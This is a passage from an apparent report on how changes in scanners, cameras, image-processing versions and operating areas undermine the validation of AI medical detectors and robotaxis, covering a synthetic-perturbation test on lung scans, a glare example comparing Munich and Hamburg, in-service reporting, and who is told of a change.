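A smaller hospital may have no physicist to measure these things and few labelled scans of its own. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) proposes a less demanding check for such sites. The hospital takes a fixed set of scans with known nodules, alters them in software to imitate a different dose or slice thickness, and runs the detector on each version. It doesn't need raw scanner data or details of the manufacturer's reconstruction, and it can repeat the test alongside its routine scanner checks.

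Soliman tried the method on 21 scans from the public LIDC-IDRI collection, with 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. The detector was the LUNA16-trained network from Soliman's kernel study, without further adjustment. Soliman added noise to imitate two lower doses and averaged neighbouring slices to imitate thicker slices. A detection counted as correct if it lay within 15 mm of a nodule's centre, which is generous for small nodules.

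| Version of the scans | Nodules found (of 126) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% |
| Lower dose, labelled 50% | 53 | 42.1% |
| Lower dose, labelled 25% | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The detector found 24 fewer nodules with 5 mm slices, and its detection rate was lowest for those slices at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. This supports the example specification's exclusion of 5 mm slices. The other differences are four or five nodules and could be due to chance. The dose results are also hard to use, because Soliman describes the doses in one place as reduced by 25% and 50% and in another as reduced to 25% and 50%.

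The low score on the original scans is a bigger concern. Although Soliman treats these scans as external data, they should have resembled the detector's training data because LUNA16's scans come from LIDC-IDRI. In one scan the detector found none of ten nodules, and in another its confident marks were in the wrong places. Some of these failures may come from how the study converted the files or matched positions. A hospital should therefore confirm that the detector reproduces its expected result on unaltered scans before drawing conclusions from the altered ones.

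With that precaution, the method suits changes that a hospital plans, such as a move to thicker slices. It is less useful for a scanner upgrade, because the hospital would first have to know how the upgrade changes the images in order to imitate those changes. A few dozen real scans from the upgraded machine would be better evidence.

### New cities and changed cameras

A robotaxi company that enters another city changes the conditions in which its cameras work, even if it installs nothing new. The UN's draft guidance on automated driving, UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), covers this case. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a text proposed in July 2026, the company might not have to change its operational design domain (ODD) if the new area lies within the existing bounds and the company has considered the conditions there. It would have to amend its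 safety case if traffic laws or behaviour differ from those with which the system has been shown to comply. This wording could still change.

A company considering a new area should compare camera conditions as well as streets and laws, although differences in laws and behaviour are the easiest to spot. Suppose it has tested the example car in Munich and wants to drive in Hamburg, under the same national traffic law. In late December the noon sun stands about 18 degrees above the horizon in Munich but only 13 degrees in Hamburg. A level camera with the longer lens and an image 1,080 pixels high covers about 15 degrees above the horizon. On a street that runs towards the sun, the sun is therefore above the picture for about three hours around midday in Munich, but never in Hamburg. Both cities meet an ODD of "daylight of at least 2,000 lux, dry road", yet glare would affect a larger share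 of the images in Hamburg.

If a vehicle's safety case relies on tests with one camera sensor and image signal processor (ISP) version, changing the sensor removes part of the supporting evidence, even if the operational design domain (ODD) stays the same. UN vehicle regulations ordinarily require a manufacturer to notify the approval authority when it modifies an approved type, and the authority decides whether it needs further tests. The manufacturer can reduce the work by showing that the new camera produces images within the ranges in its acquisition annex. Without such an annex, it has little basis for calling the two cameras equivalent.

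### What reports from the road add

In-service reporting means a manufacturer sends authorities information about crashes and other safety problems after sale. It can reveal failures too rare for tests to find. If a failure occurs once in a million kilometres on average, a test programme of 300,000 kilometres has a 74% chance of missing it. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would encounter it about every five days.

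Such reports help with acquisition problems only if they include the state of the equipment. Suppose a tenth of the fleet receives a new ISP version that triples the rate of missed pedestrians. The fleet-wide rate rises by only 20%, which could be mistaken for a seasonal change. If every report includes the ISP version and the last calibration date, an analyst can compare the two groups. The manufacturer also has to recognise the failures. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility.

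A company can also discover after release that its vehicles don't cope with a condition they meet in service. In *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction zones issue*, Leggett (2026) reported on 19 June that the robotaxi company Waymo was recalling vehicles over an issue with freeway construction zones. Construction can change a road inside the permitted area overnight, without any change to the car. A company can respond by improving how its cars handle construction zones or by excluding the zones from the ODD. Exclusion works only if the car recognises the zone in time or the company learns of it beforehand.

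Waymo operates its own robotaxis, so it can restrict where they drive without waiting for owners to act. The maker of a nodule detector has less control, because hospitals decide which scans to send and may have to install its updates themselves.

### Who is told of a change

The party that makes a change usually knows about it, but the party that verified the limit may not.

| Change | Who normally knows | Who may not find out |
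|---|---|---|
| New scanner or protocol | Hospital | Maker of the nodule detector |
| Scanner software upgrade | Scanner maker, hospital's technical staff | Maker of the nodule detector, radiologists |
| New version of the nodule detector | Its maker, and hospitals if it notifies them | Radiologists, if the hospital doesn't pass on the notice |
| New camera or ISP version | Supplier, and the carmaker if their contract requires notice | Car owner |
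| Replaced windscreen | Repair shop, owner | Carmaker |
| New city | Company that operates the cars | Approval authority, if the company sees no need to amend its safety case |

If nobody passes on the information, responsibility falls differently in the two sectors. The practice parameter places ultimate responsibility and liability for care on the hospital's imaging practice and the clinicians who use the AI product. The ACR also states that its parameters are educational and do not set a legal standard of care, so a court could divide the blame differently. A hospital may still find it hard to show that it acted carefully if it accepted a scanner upgrade and never retested the detector. But it can't easily judge an upgrade if the scanner maker hasn't described how it affects the images.

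For cars, the carmaker is more clearly responsible, and the EU's valet-parking rules make this explicit. The carmaker therefore has a strong reason to require suppliers to report every ISP change. Repairs and aftermarket kits weaken this arrangement, because a garage may have no contract with the carmaker, and the buyer of a comma.ai unit installs the cameras personally.

Hospitals could adopt the carmakers' approach. A service contract could require the scanner maker to announce any change to reconstruction in advance and to supply sample images from before and after the change. The hospital could then run those images through the nodule detector before the upgrade is used on patients, and tell the detector's maker if the results differ.
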